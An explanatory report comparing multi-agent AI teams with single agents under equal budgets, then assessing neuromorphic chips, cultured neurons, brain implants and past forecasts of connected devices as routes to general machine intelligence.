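Suppose a staircase light has a switch on each of three floors and is on when an odd number of switches are up, so flipping any switch changes it. If people are equally likely to leave each switch up or down, readings from only two switches give no information about whether the light is on. Three sensors together can determine this with only two one-bit messages. The first-floor sensor sends its reading to the second-floor sensor, which works out whether an odd number of the first two switches are up. It sends that result to the third-floor sensor, which combines it with its own reading.

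Connecting these devices produces information that none of them provides alone, as supporters of the merging claim expect. But the benefit comes from combining the evidence, which doesn't require the devices to be intelligent. One computer that received all three readings would do equally well. Readings from real sensors also tend to overlap. A thermometer and a smoke detector can each give some warning of a fire, so the evidence from the second is only partly new.

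A team has an advantage over one central model when no one can gather all the data in one place. There may be too much of it, or its owners may refuse to share it, as rival carmakers do with data on their customers' trips. An agent at each company could study that company's data and share only its conclusions.

Sending conclusions instead of data can lose information, however. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026), the argument rests on a standard result called the data processing inequality. If agents write their messages M from a full set of evidence C, then M cannot contain more information about the answer than C:

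I(answer; C) ≥ I(answer; M)

An ideal single agent with all of C can always match a team whose last member sees only the messages M, because it could write the same messages itself and reason from them in the same way. But real models overlook facts in long or confusing texts, so a team that sorts the evidence first could do better.

### The same budget for one agent

If five agents discuss a question for three rounds, they call a language model 15 times, while a single agent that answers without discussion calls it once. A higher score for the team might come from the discussion or just from the extra computation. An equal-budget comparison separates the two by letting the single agent use as much computation as the team. The usual method is to ask one model the same question many times, without showing it its earlier answers, and take the most common answer.

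In an experiment that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reanalyzes, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time across 14 combinations of model and test, and a team of five agents that debated was right 71.5% of the time. But a simple vote among the five agents' first answers, before they read one another's, was right 74.7% of the time. Debate appeared to add 4.5 percentage points when compared with a single answer, but it actually undid part of the gain from voting.

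Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's audit covers 516 team configurations from nine published studies. In the eight studies whose baselines used repeated sampling or a matched budget, teams trailed by 4.2 points on average, and they trailed on average in each study. In the ninth study, teams were 2 points ahead. Teams beat a single answer in 123 comparisons, but they lost that lead in 53 of them when compared with repeated sampling instead.

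Six of the nine studies behind this average began as skeptical audits, so they may not represent research on teams as a whole. Many of the comparisons also did not hold any resource exactly equal. In those that did, for example by matching the number of steps, the deficit was only 1.2 points.

Discussion can lower accuracy because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round, 20% of the agents with a wrong answer switch to the right one, and 10% of those with the right answer switch to a wrong one. Accuracy then moves toward

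0.20 ÷ (0.20 + 0.10) = 67%

A team that starts at 50% accuracy improves, but one that starts at 80% falls to 76% after one round of discussion. Talking therefore carries more risk for stronger agents. Even a strong team can keep improving, though, if an outside check, such as a program that tests code, blocks nearly every change for the worse.

### Finance, Minecraft and the 45% rule

The largest controlled comparison is by Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran 260 configurations of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked alone and in four types of team: agents that worked separately, agents that reported to an orchestrator, agents that talked to one another, and a mix of the last two. Teams and single agents had the same tools and the same limit on total steps.

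| Task | Single agent's score | Best team's change | Worst team's change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent's score, so +80.8% in finance means the score rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all tasks and team types was −0.3%.

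The records of the runs help explain the range. In financial analysis, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings and assessed the effect on operations. In Minecraft, a video game in which players make objects from materials, each step depended on the one before. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

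Coordination also left less computation for each turn. Kim and colleagues report an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt for every type of system. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average, so it had roughly 670 tokens for each. Teams with both an orchestrator and direct conversation between agents took 44.3 turns, so they had about 110 tokens for each.

Kim and colleagues also looked for a rule that would predict when a team helps. In their statistical model, the benefit of adding agents is proportional to

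0.040 − 0.236 × *P*

where *P* is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above the average. The benefit disappears at *P* = 0.17, which corresponds to a score of about 45%. Above that, more agents tend to make the result worse.

The exact threshold is uncertain. The plausible range for the first number runs from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be well above or below 45%. The second number was no longer statistically significant once Kim and colleagues accounted for having data from only six tests. Some teams also improved on office tasks, even though the single agent already scored 62.9%. The general tendency is more credible than the exact threshold because it fits how persuasion works among agents that are usually right.

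Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45% rule in customer service. Their team of agents had an orchestrator that talked to a simulated customer, an agent that used the company's database and an agent that advised on company policy. They limited the tokens the team could write, based on how many the single agent used. Over about 7,950 conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers, the team scored 28 points lower than the single agent in the main analysis. In the two cases where the single agent was weak enough for the rule to predict a benefit, the team still scored 13 and 22 points lower. Without the limit, the team at best matched the single agent, while using 5.5 times as many tokens.

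Part of this failure came from the design. The orchestrator never saw the technical descriptions of the database tools, and the database agent deviated from about three-quarters of its orders to change records. Yang and Shi built a repaired version but did not run it on the full test, so their result is good evidence that dividing a job badly hurts performance, but weaker evidence about well-designed teams.

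### When one agent loses the thread

Tran and Kiela matched a different resource, the number of tokens each system could use for thinking. They tested four models on questions that require several facts in a row, such as finding a person's birthplace, then the river that runs through it. The table gives average accuracy over all models and both sets of questions.

| System | 100 thinking tokens | 1,000 | 10,000 |
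|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0% | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Agents working in sequence | 36.4% | 37.9% | 38.7% |
| Agents with different roles | 36.3% | 38.1% | 42.3% |
| Debate | 37.0% | 38.8% | 42.0% |

At 100 tokens no system had room to think properly, so the teams' lead there is weak evidence of how well they reason. At 1,000 tokens the single agent was clearly ahead on average, but by 10,000 the best teams had almost caught up. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest model, debate scored highest on the harder questions at most budgets. The comparison is less exact for Google's models because they did not always use the thinking budget they were given.

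Tran and Kiela then damaged the evidence to test their prediction that teams would do better when a single agent could no longer use all of it. The single agent stayed ahead when they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, but the agents working in sequence were clearly better at 70%. Teams may therefore be useful for badly corrupted data, such as readings from faulty sensors. However, the single agent kept its lead when the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics.

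### Agents that keep their evidence to themselves

Agents should benefit most from conversation when the evidence is split among them, and Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All five agents saw four criteria that favored the wrong candidate. Six more criteria favored the right one, but each agent saw only two of those. To choose correctly, the agents had to share and combine what they knew.

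| System | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Vote of agents that did not talk, with nearly the same budget as debate | 1.0% |
| Debate | 18.2% |
| Agents that read messages about other questions | 24.8% |
| Random choice | 25.0% |
| One agent with all the evidence | 92.5% |

Debate did much better than a vote but worse than choosing at random. Every agent mentioned all of its private evidence in only 6% of cases. Most agents initially favored the wrong candidate and then took one another's agreement as confirmation. The single agent with all the evidence used 777 tokens, while the debate used 23,604.

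The main model in this test, Llama 3.1 8B, is a small model from 2024, and today's leading models would probably share their evidence more fully. But the experiment reveals a step that is assumed in the parity example. Information in a network is useful only if the agent that has it recognizes its importance, passes it on, and finds a reader who uses it correctly.

### How many agents thirty agents are worth

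The French engineer Maximilien Ringelmann found that people pull less hard, on average, as their group gets larger. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, look for a similar effect in AI teams. They measure how many independent agents would provide as much variety as the actual team, using a formula from survey research:

effective size = *N* ÷ (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ)

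*N* is the number of agents, and ρ measures how strongly their answers agree, from 0 for independent answers to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.5, thirty agents are equivalent to 30 ÷ 15.5, or about 1.9, independent agents. A million would be equivalent to just under 2, because the effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ.

Agreement may also change as a team grows. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this with the rule ρ = *c* × *N*^(−β). If β is zero, agreement stays at *c* and the effective size cannot exceed 1 ÷ *c*. If β is between zero and one, each new agent increases the effective size, but by less than the one before. Measurements on teams of up to five agents predicted the effective size of teams of up to thirty with an average error of 5% to 12%, depending on the model.

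β was close to zero for debating teams, so they had a ceiling. The table compares teams made of copies of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, with teams that mixed models from three developers.

| Test | Ceiling with one model | Ceiling with three models |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult multiple-choice questions | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| Arithmetic word problems | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| Graduate-level science questions | 1.2 | 1.8 |

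On the arithmetic problems, agents that only reviewed their own answers kept much more variety than agents that debated. Thirty of them were equivalent to about six independent agents. Self-review also raised accuracy by 18.2 points, compared with 16.4 for debate. Agents that read answers to unrelated problems kept as much variety as those that reviewed their own work. Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the improvement usually credited to debate comes from agents reconsidering their answers, not from reading what other agents write.

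A team can have a low effective size and still do good work. Thirty agents that all give the correct answer count as only one by this measure. The law describes teams in which every agent answers the same question, but in the financial report each agent does a different part of the job, so agreement between their outputs is not the problem.

Mixing models gives a team more variety, but it can lower the team's performance if the added members are weaker. In a small test of web research by Kim and colleagues, teams with an orchestrator and models of mixed strength scored 12.6 points lower, on average, than teams made up only of the strong model. For variety to help, members need to be better than the others at something, not just different from them.

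### Teams that did better

The one study in the audit that favored teams, *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026), tuned them carefully. It compared 34 configurations of single agents and teams on reasoning questions and estimated the computing time each would need. All the agents in the main comparison were copies of Llama 3.1 70B. A single answer was right 64.3% of the time. With up to about 20 times as much computation, the best results were 68.7% for repeated sampling, 70.0% for debate and 71.4% for a "mixture of agents".

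In the winning mixture, five copies of the model each write an answer. In each of two further rounds, every copy reads all five latest answers and writes an improved one. One more copy then reads the final five and gives the team's result, for a total of 16 calls to the model. Unlike a vote, which only picks the most common answer, this method lets a later copy use a good argument that only one earlier copy found. All the copies have the same evidence, so the gain comes from better use of computation rather than new information.

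Wunderlich and colleagues did test a single model with a comparable budget, so this is the best evidence here for teams on ordinary questions. But the lead of 2.7 points is small. With 1,000 questions, each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, and choosing the best of many configurations tends to inflate the winner's score. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found the opposite on the same test with the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where a simpler mixture scored 7.2 points lower than repeated sampling. Neither experiment used a model trained to reason at length before answering, as the leading models now are.

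Wunderlich and colleagues also found that a better model helped far more than a bigger team. No arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 53%, even with more computation than the 70-billion-parameter model needed to score 64.3% with one answer.

Writing software with a mathematical proof of correctness should suit a team of agents especially well, because a computer can check each part of the proof. Gloeckle, Bakšys and colleagues (2026) built such a team in *WybeCoder*. One agent writes a program, and software lists the statements whose proofs would show that the program is correct. Other agents try to prove these statements in parallel. If an agent decides that a statement can't be proved, it asks for a change to the program, and the team keeps any finished proofs that still apply.

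For comparison, the researchers gave single agents 16 separate attempts at each problem and counted the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Those attempts could use 512 turns in total, while the team could use 1,024.

| Model | Repeated single agents | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 74.1% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 | 64.6% | 57.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63.3% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.6% | 57.7% |

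The single agents did better with three of the four models, even though the team could use twice as many turns. Turns vary in length, so the budgets are only roughly comparable. On harder programs for sorting lists, the team kept making progress over hundreds of calls to the model. Gloeckle and colleagues describe this as anecdotal evidence that the method works for larger jobs.

AI systems completed much bigger projects in 2026. Genewein and colleagues list the translation of Bun, a program of about 500,000 lines, from one programming language to another in under two weeks, a search that found nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, and a multi-agent system in which ideas for new uses of existing drugs compete in tournaments. They don't compare any of these projects with a single agent's work on the same budget, so the examples don't show how much teamwork contributed.

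Speed is the most obvious advantage of a team on such projects. An agent that could translate 5,000 lines a day would need 100 days for 500,000 lines, while ten such agents working without interruption would need ten days. If a tenth of the work had to be done in order, such as fitting the translated parts together, ten agents would need 10 + 90 ÷ 10 = 19 days, and no number of agents could finish in under ten. Finishing in 19 days instead of 100 is valuable, but a single agent with the same total budget and more time might produce the same program.

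### Solving more and being more general

A team solves more if it completes a larger number of tasks. It is more general if it can do kinds of task that no member could do with the whole team's budget. The difference is easy to see with ten kinds of task and 100 examples of each:

| System | Kinds of task it can do | Success rate on those | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8 | 60% | 480 |
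| Team A | 8 | 80% | 640 |
| Team B | 9 | 60% | 540 |

Team A solves the most, but only Team B is more general than the single agent.

Almost all the equal-budget experiments measure the kind of gain that Team A has. Kim and colleagues come closest to measuring breadth, because they used six kinds of task. But single agents already succeeded in nearly a third or more of their attempts at each kind, so the teams did not make any new kind of task possible. In financial analysis, where the teams had great success, they improved at something a single agent could already do.

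The result also depends on what the single agent is allowed to use. In the example of the financial report, no agent could do the job alone because each had only some of the tools. A developer could make any team look more general than its members by withholding one tool from each member. A fair comparison would give one agent all the tools, evidence and budget. The leading models of December 2026 can search, read filings, write code and draft a report, so the financial report no longer requires four agents.

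Nearly all the teams in these experiments consisted of copies of the same general-purpose model, so every member already had the general ability. Genewein and colleagues observe that the specialists in today's AI teams are also often one general model with different instructions. They think the efficiency gains often come from working in parallel, not from specialization.

The pairing of GPT-6 Astra with the specialized robot model π0.5 is a better example of a patchwork. Astra corrected the target before π0.5 took over. Each model had an ability the other lacked because of its training, not its instructions. But Astra is itself a general-purpose model, and it used π0.5 much as it would use any other tool. None of these experiments tested the most interesting form of the patchwork hypothesis, in which general ability comes from members that are all much narrower than the whole.

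A team of AI agents can most easily make up for an ability that one member lacks when another member has it. But today's leading models share some of their most important weaknesses, including a lack of lasting learning, and an orchestrator can't fix a shared weakness by passing the task to another model. It could assign one agent to keep notes for the others, but a single agent can keep notes too. A team is more likely to become fully general if developers add a member that learns in a new way, and that member might be useful on its own.

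## Brain-like chips, living neurons and brain implants

Some writers expect new hardware, rather than another program, to produce a machine that learns in a new way. The best-known account of merging technologies is *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance*, a 2002 report that Mihail Roco and William Sims Bainbridge edited for the US National Science Foundation and the Department of Commerce. It argued that nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science were converging because all four could increasingly work on matter at the molecular scale. Its contributors expected fast, direct connections between brains and machines within 10 to 20 years. They proposed a "Human Cognome Project" to map the workings of the mind, and suggested that by the end of the century humanity might become like a single interconnected brain.

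As its title indicates, the report was mainly about improving people. In its main scenarios, technology extends human intelligence, which Vinge called intelligence amplification, so the report is weak support for a separate machine intelligence. But several of the technologies it proposed now exist in early forms, so researchers can measure what they add.

### Chips that compute with spikes

An ordinary processor moves data back and forth between its memory and its calculating circuits. A neuromorphic chip instead spreads its memory among many small circuits that imitate neurons and send one another brief signals called spikes. In a simple design, each circuit keeps a running total. Incoming spikes raise the total, and some of it leaks at every time step. When the total reaches a threshold, the circuit sends a spike and resets the total to zero.

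Suppose the threshold is 1 and a circuit keeps 90% of its total from one step to the next. If it receives 0.4 at every step, its total goes from 0.4 to 0.76 to 1.084, so it fires on the third step. If it receives only 0.05, the total levels off at 0.5 and the circuit never fires.

A brain-like chip saves energy by doing little work for neurons that aren't firing. Intel's Loihi 2 chip has up to 1 million neurons and 120 million connections, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). If 5% of the neurons fired in one step, the chip would process about 6 million signals, compared with 120 million for a program that calculated every connection.

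The same survey describes two very large systems. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories in the US, has 1.15 billion neurons on 1,152 Loihi 2 chips. China's Darwin Monkey has over 2 billion neurons and 100 billion connections, and draws about 2,000 watts. It has about 2% as many neurons as a human brain, but only about 50 connections per neuron, compared with an average of more than 1,000 in the brain.

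One of the largest measured savings comes from a simulation of a worm's nervous system. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) reports that Loihi 2 ran the full model 1,211 times faster than a small conventional computer, using 0.0458% of the energy. The conventional computer used NEURON, a general-purpose program for simulating nerve cells in detail, so some of the gap may come from the software. The advantage grew with model size, because Loihi 2 took almost the same time for all three sizes tested. The full model was still tiny, since the worm has only 302 neurons.

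The savings for language models are smaller. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) cites a 2024 project that ran a language model on several Loihi 2 chips with as little as a tenth of the energy used by small graphics processors for portable devices. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) describes a model with 370 million parameters in which most units stay silent. Its researchers estimate, from measurements of an earlier model, that on Loihi chips this would cut the energy per token by a further factor of 3.5 for reading a prompt and 5.4 for writing an answer. The new model performs about as well as ordinary models with 400 to 500 million parameters, which are very weak by the standards of December 2026.

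These are gains in efficiency, not ability. They could increase ability indirectly by letting developers run a larger model, or run a model for longer, on the same electricity. But the language-model results concern running small models, while general ability has come from training large ones. Spikes also make training harder. Because a circuit either fires or doesn't, a slight change to one connection usually has no effect on the output, and so doesn't show which way to adjust the connection. Developers get around this by treating the threshold as gradual during training, or by converting a model they trained in the ordinary way.

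A neuromorphic system would matter more to this question if it kept learning many kinds of task without losing old skills. Some chips for wearable devices already learn as they run, but only for narrow jobs. Even if a chip learned broadly, the reason might be its learning method rather than the chip itself, and an ordinary chip could run that method more slowly, as it could run Numenta's method. Under integrated information theory, physical feedback in a brain-like chip could make it conscious even if an ordinary computer running the same network is not, but being conscious would not improve the chip's answers.

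### Quantum computers

Quantum computers store information in the joint state of many quantum bits, and their algorithms arrange for wrong answers to cancel out. This gives enormous speedups on a few problems, such as factoring large numbers, and a smaller speedup on general search. Finding one item among a million takes about 800 steps instead of an average of 500,000. In October 2025, Google reported that its Willow chip had run a physics calculation 13,000 times faster than a leading supercomputer could. That result has no direct connection to general intelligence. Given enough time and memory, an ordinary computer can solve any problem a quantum computer can, so the advantage is speed. To matter to this question, a quantum computer would have to train or run a general-purpose model better than ordinary chips do at the same cost, and nobody has shown that one can.

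### Neurons that learned Pong

Living neurons communicate with electrical pulses, so a chip covered in electrodes can both stimulate and record them. The Australian company Cortical Labs sells such a system, the CL1, with human neurons grown from stem cells. *Evaluating Encoding Strategies for Closed-Loop Classification in Biological Neural Networks* (2026) describes a version with about 800,000 neurons and 60 usable electrodes, or about one for every 13,000 neurons. Software sends the neurons pulses of a chosen strength, frequency and duration, and the chip records when each electrode detects a spike.

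The company's researchers had used an earlier system, DishBrain, to connect neurons to the video game Pong. Kagan, Kitchen and colleagues (2022), in *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. Eight electrodes signaled the ball's position through the place and frequency of their pulses.
2. Software compared the activity in other regions of the chip, and moved the paddle up or down accordingly.
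3. If the paddle hit the ball, all the electrodes gave a brief, regular pulse. If it missed, the cells received four seconds of unpredictable stimulation.

The researchers chose this feedback because of a theory that neurons act to make their input more predictable. They measured the average number of hits before a miss in 399 sessions, comparing the first 5 minutes of play with the next 15. Mouse and human neurons both improved. A chip without cells did not, and neither did a paddle moved by random noise or by neurons that received no information about the ball. Human neurons started worse than most of these controls but finished better than all of them.

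In a further 486 sessions, the cells improved only when they received both kinds of feedback. Information about the ball's position did not help by itself. Performance did not rise significantly over three days of testing, so the experiment shows learning within a session but not across days.

Kagan and colleagues called the cells sentient, by which they meant "responsive to sensory impressions" through adaptive internal processes. Most people use the word for the capacity to feel, which the experiment did not test. Neuroscientists quickly questioned the term, according to Live in the Future's *biocomputing neurons for sale*. Whether the cells are intelligent is a separate dispute. The stronger objection is that they learned only to move one paddle, somewhat better than chance, which is an extremely narrow form of learning. A weaker objection is that only the researchers knew there was a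 game, while the cells just received orderly or disorderly pulses. A brain also receives only signals from the senses, so this objection would rule out intelligence in brains too.

The researchers also suggested in 2022 that a general biological intelligence might arrive before AGI. Since then, general-purpose models have advanced much further than cultured neurons.

### From Doom to a six-by-six grid

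In February 2026, Cortical Labs showed 200,000 neurons playing Doom, a shooting game set in a three-dimensional maze. Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’* reports that the system did better than random firing but often lost. It is unclear how much the neurons contributed. *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence* (Buntz, 2026) explains that ordinary neural networks chose the pulses sent to the neurons and turned the resulting spikes into moves, and that these networks were learning too. Sean Cole, the independent developer who built the system, warned in his notes that the network reading the spikes might learn to play the game by itself. He included settings that let others test for this.

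*Embodied Neurocomputation* (Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by keeping the software fixed, so that only the cells could learn. The cells steered a simulated agent toward food on a grid of 36 squares. They received one of three "odor" signals: one for food to the left, one for food straight ahead, and one for food to the right or behind. The agent could turn left, go forward or turn right. The researchers tested roughly 1,300 combinations of electrical settings in about 4,000 hours of trials and found 12 that consistently produced learning.

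With the best-performing 1% of settings, the cells chose the action matching the signal 39% of the time in the first of five rounds and 53% in the last, compared with 33% by chance. With the best 10%, the rate rose only from 35% to 42%. Two checks provide good evidence that the cells learned. A chip without cells stayed near 10%, and the improvement vanished on average when the researchers shuffled which region of the chip stood for which action.

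The cells also scored 1.18 to 1.25 times as high as a standard learning program with the same amount of practice, and the program needed at least four times as many rounds to catch up. But the program was a network with only eight hidden units, and with up to 200 times the original practice it reached about 75% of the maximum score. Three fixed rules, one for each value of the signal, would do well without any practice. The experiment suggests that neurons can learn from little practice, but it does not show that they can do anything a conventional computer can't.

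Since then, Cortical Labs has used neurons to direct a robot dog to a target on a simple map, though *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells* (Nield, 2026) notes that the method is not yet fast or efficient. The company has also linked 15 CL1 units. According to Xataka's *Alguien ha conectado quince "minicerebros" neuronales formando una mente colmena*, the best single unit scored 40% of the maximum on a grid task, several units deciding together scored 70%, and specialized groups scored nearly 80%. On a symbol-recognition test, seven units raised accuracy from 80% to 99%.

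This seems to support the merging claim, but much of the gain could come from averaging out noise. If seven independent units are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 97% of the time, even if the units exchange no information. Units playing a paddle game seemed to divide up control of the paddle without instructions, which is better evidence of cooperation, but the results are preliminary.

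### What living cells would have to show

Living neurons differ from ordinary AI in ways some critics consider essential. They make their own proteins and membranes, as Jaeger requires, although a machine has to feed them. They may also have the causal powers that Searle attributed to brains. By these criteria, a culture of neurons is a better candidate than a language model for a different kind of intelligence, but it performs far worse.

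Energy efficiency is a common argument for using living cells. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and Zhou and colleagues measured a median of 22.7 watts for a CL1. But the brain has 86 billion neurons and a CL1 has at most about 800,000, so the device uses roughly 100,000 times as much power per neuron, mostly because of the equipment around the cells. In a larger system, more cells could share some of that equipment. In August 2026, the National University of Singapore and its partners unveiled a rack of 20 units with about 16 million neurons, which would use 800 to 1,000 watts. According to IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026), nobody has published a benchmark of what the rack can do.

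The cells also die after about six months, and a new culture has to learn its task again, whereas a developer can copy a trained language model exactly. The best settings Zhou and colleagues found for teaching the cells did work on other cultures, but they didn't carry over what earlier cells had learned.

In the latest result, researchers at the University of Nebraska trained a CL1 in minutes to play the racing game Mario Kart, and it could still play after training on other tasks, according to Al Bayan's *خلايا دماغية للإيجار.. هل تستأجر الشركات عقلك مستقبلاً؟*. The follow-up experiments on retention are unpublished. The team used reservoir computing, in which software learns to interpret the cells' responses and the cells themselves need not learn anything. The skill may therefore be stored in the software, and the result may show only that the cells kept responding in a similar way, not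 that they achieved the lasting learning that language models lack.

To matter to this question, cultured neurons would have to learn several very different tasks through changes in the cells themselves, retain them for weeks, and beat a good conventional program given the same practice. So far they have learned simple games and grid tasks.

### Ten bits a second

A brain implant connects a computer to a patient who already has general intelligence. Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, had 21 participants in January 2026, and no health authority has approved its device for general use. The implant records neurons in areas that control the hands and arms, and software turns their activity into cursor movements or letters. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* gives the company's own performance figures. Several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits a second, the average range for an able-bodied person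 using a mouse, and one has exceeded that range. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements.

Ten bits a second is like correctly choosing one of 1,024 targets every second. Over a 16-hour day, that adds up to 72 kilobytes, or about 12,000 words of plain text. A home internet connection that uploads 60 million bits a second is 6 million times faster. Matching the speed of a computer mouse is life-changing for a paralyzed person, but it is far from the broadband link between minds and machines imagined in the 2002 report.

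Speech is the newest use. In a separate trial, software decodes activity from brain areas that control the mouth, tongue and vocal cords. ΤΑ ΝΕΑ's *Η ώρα της τηλεπάθειας ήρθε! Η Neuralink μετέτρεψε σκέψεις ασθενούς σε ομιλία* (2026) reports that Kenneth Shock, who has the nerve disease ALS, used it to speak in a synthetic version of his own voice. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) reports that in November a participant in the trial phoned his wife and gave commands to Grok, an AI agent that can carry out tasks on a computer. Neuralink tested these functions with only one person and has not published their speed or accuracy.

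That participant's brain is connected to an AI, but the combination is not the distinct machine intelligence that merging technologies are supposed to produce. The participant's general ability comes from the brain, and the agent would do the same work for someone who typed the command. If the implant failed, the participant and the agent would each be as intelligent as before, although the participant would lose a vital means of communication.

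The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of a person's mind if the person relies on it as others rely on memory. By that standard an implant could be part of a mind, but so could a phone. Putting a device inside the skull therefore makes no difference in kind. This would be less clear if an implant took over much of the brain's work, such as forming memories or making plans, but today's implants mainly send a person's intentions to a computer.

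A useful test would give the same person the same AI model twice, once through an implant and once through an ordinary screen and keyboard. The person would have to be able to use both, which rules out many of today's patients. If the person could solve kinds of problems with the implant that they could not solve with the keyboard, even with extra time, the connection itself would have added something. Even then, the result would be a more capable person, or a partnership between person and machine, unless the machine could do the new work alone.

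## How near: old forecasts checked, new ones compared

The 2002 report's deadline for fast links between brains and machines has passed, as have several other dates that people set for merging technologies, so anyone can now check these forecasts.

### Vinge's window

In March 1993, Vinge wrote that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He knew of the complaint that AI enthusiasts had already been saying this for thirty years, so he gave a range of dates, writing that he would be surprised if anyone created such an intelligence before 2005 or after 2030.

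Vinge was right that it wouldn't happen before 2005. His thirty-year mark, 2023, was too early, because even the models of December 2026 don't surpass people in every area. They have helped prove theorems that no mathematician had been able to prove, yet they fall short of Epoch AI's standards for ordinary office work. His limit of 2030 is still four years away. Vinge has already done better than the mathematician I. J. Good, whom he quotes. In the 1960s, Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an "ultraintelligent machine" before the century ended.

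Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He wrote that if his forecast failed, hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s and nothing would ever "wake up". That slowdown did not come. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades. But Vinge's dates cover four routes to superhuman intelligence, and most progress since then has come through only one of them, more capable computers. If superhuman intelligence appears in a data center by 2030, he will have been right about the date, but that won't be evidence that networks wake up.

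### Fifty billion devices and a trillion sensors

In February 2010, Hans Vestberg, the head of the network-equipment maker Ericsson, made the most famous forecast about connected devices, that there would be 50 billion of them. Ericsson's *Transformation of people, business and society through broadband* (2010) records the number but no year. Six weeks later he told Fortune (2010) that the world would reach that number by 2020. Dave Evans, then at Cisco, published the same forecast in 2011, and in 2012 IBM predicted a trillion devices by 2015, according to IEEE Spectrum's *The Internet of Fewer Things* (2016). By 2016, Evans had lowered his figure for 2020 to 30 billion.

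The World Economic Forum's *Is this the future of the Internet of Things?* reported that unnamed experts expected a trillion networked sensors by 2022, and up to 45 trillion in 20 years. The 2022 date probably comes from the Forum's *Deep Shift* (2015), a survey that drew 816 responses from technology executives and specialists. The organizers averaged the years people gave but left out everyone who answered "never", which made the average earlier than the whole group's opinion.

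| Forecast | Predicted | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Ericsson, 2010 | 50 billion devices by 2020 | 21.1 billion in 2025 |
| IBM, 2012 | 1 trillion devices by 2015 | 6.4 to 17.6 billion in 2016 |
| World Economic Forum survey, 2015 | 1 trillion connected sensors by 2022 | No direct count |
| IoT Analytics, 2018 | About 21.5 billion devices in 2025 | 21.1 billion in 2025 |

The 2016 estimates vary so much because analysts define a connected device differently. The lower estimate and the 2025 count both leave out phones, tablets and computers. Even with perhaps 10 billion of those added, the 2025 total would be far below 50 billion, five years after the deadline. IoT Analytics projects that the world will pass 50 billion by 2035, according to IoT Business News, which would make Vestberg's forecast up to 15 years early.

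For the forecast of a trillion sensors to be right, each connected device in 2025 would have needed an average of 47. Many devices, such as shelf labels and lamps, have one sensor or none, so the forecast was almost certainly wrong. Sensor shipments were still large. In *IoTエッジデバイスを支えるセンサー業界の今後*, 樋崎 and 大塚 put them at about 40 billion in fiscal 2017, which they considered close to the path that campaigners for a trillion sensors had laid out in 2014. At that rate, shipping a trillion would take 25 years, and not every sensor is connected to a network.

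The 2018 forecast by IoT Analytics missed by only about 2%. It projected an existing market seven years ahead, whereas Vestberg's number was a vision for an industry he wanted to encourage. Respondents to the 2015 survey were also poor judges of other technologies, with 78% expecting driverless cars to make up a tenth of the cars on US roads by 2025.

### Whether AI grew with the devices

Forecasts of device numbers gave a timetable to the claim that merging technologies would produce machine intelligence. The World Economic Forum's *What happens when the Internet of Things becomes artificially intelligent?* cited the 50 billion devices expected by 2020 and suggested that combining AI with the Internet of Things might produce a conscious web. General-purpose AI advanced enormously with fewer than half the expected devices, though the shortfall should have held it back if the number of devices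 drove machine intelligence.

The growth rates also differ greatly. IoT Analytics (2026) reports that the number of devices grew 13% in 2025. Genewein and colleagues estimate the growth of effective compute, a measure that treats better algorithms as if they were extra chips. They multiply yearly gains from better hardware, more spending and better algorithms:

1.5 × 2.5 × 3 ≈ 11, which they round down to 10 times a year

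At 13% annual growth, the number of devices would not quite double in five years, while effective compute would grow 100,000-fold. In the six months that AI took to master ARC-AGI-3, the number of devices would have grown by about 6%.

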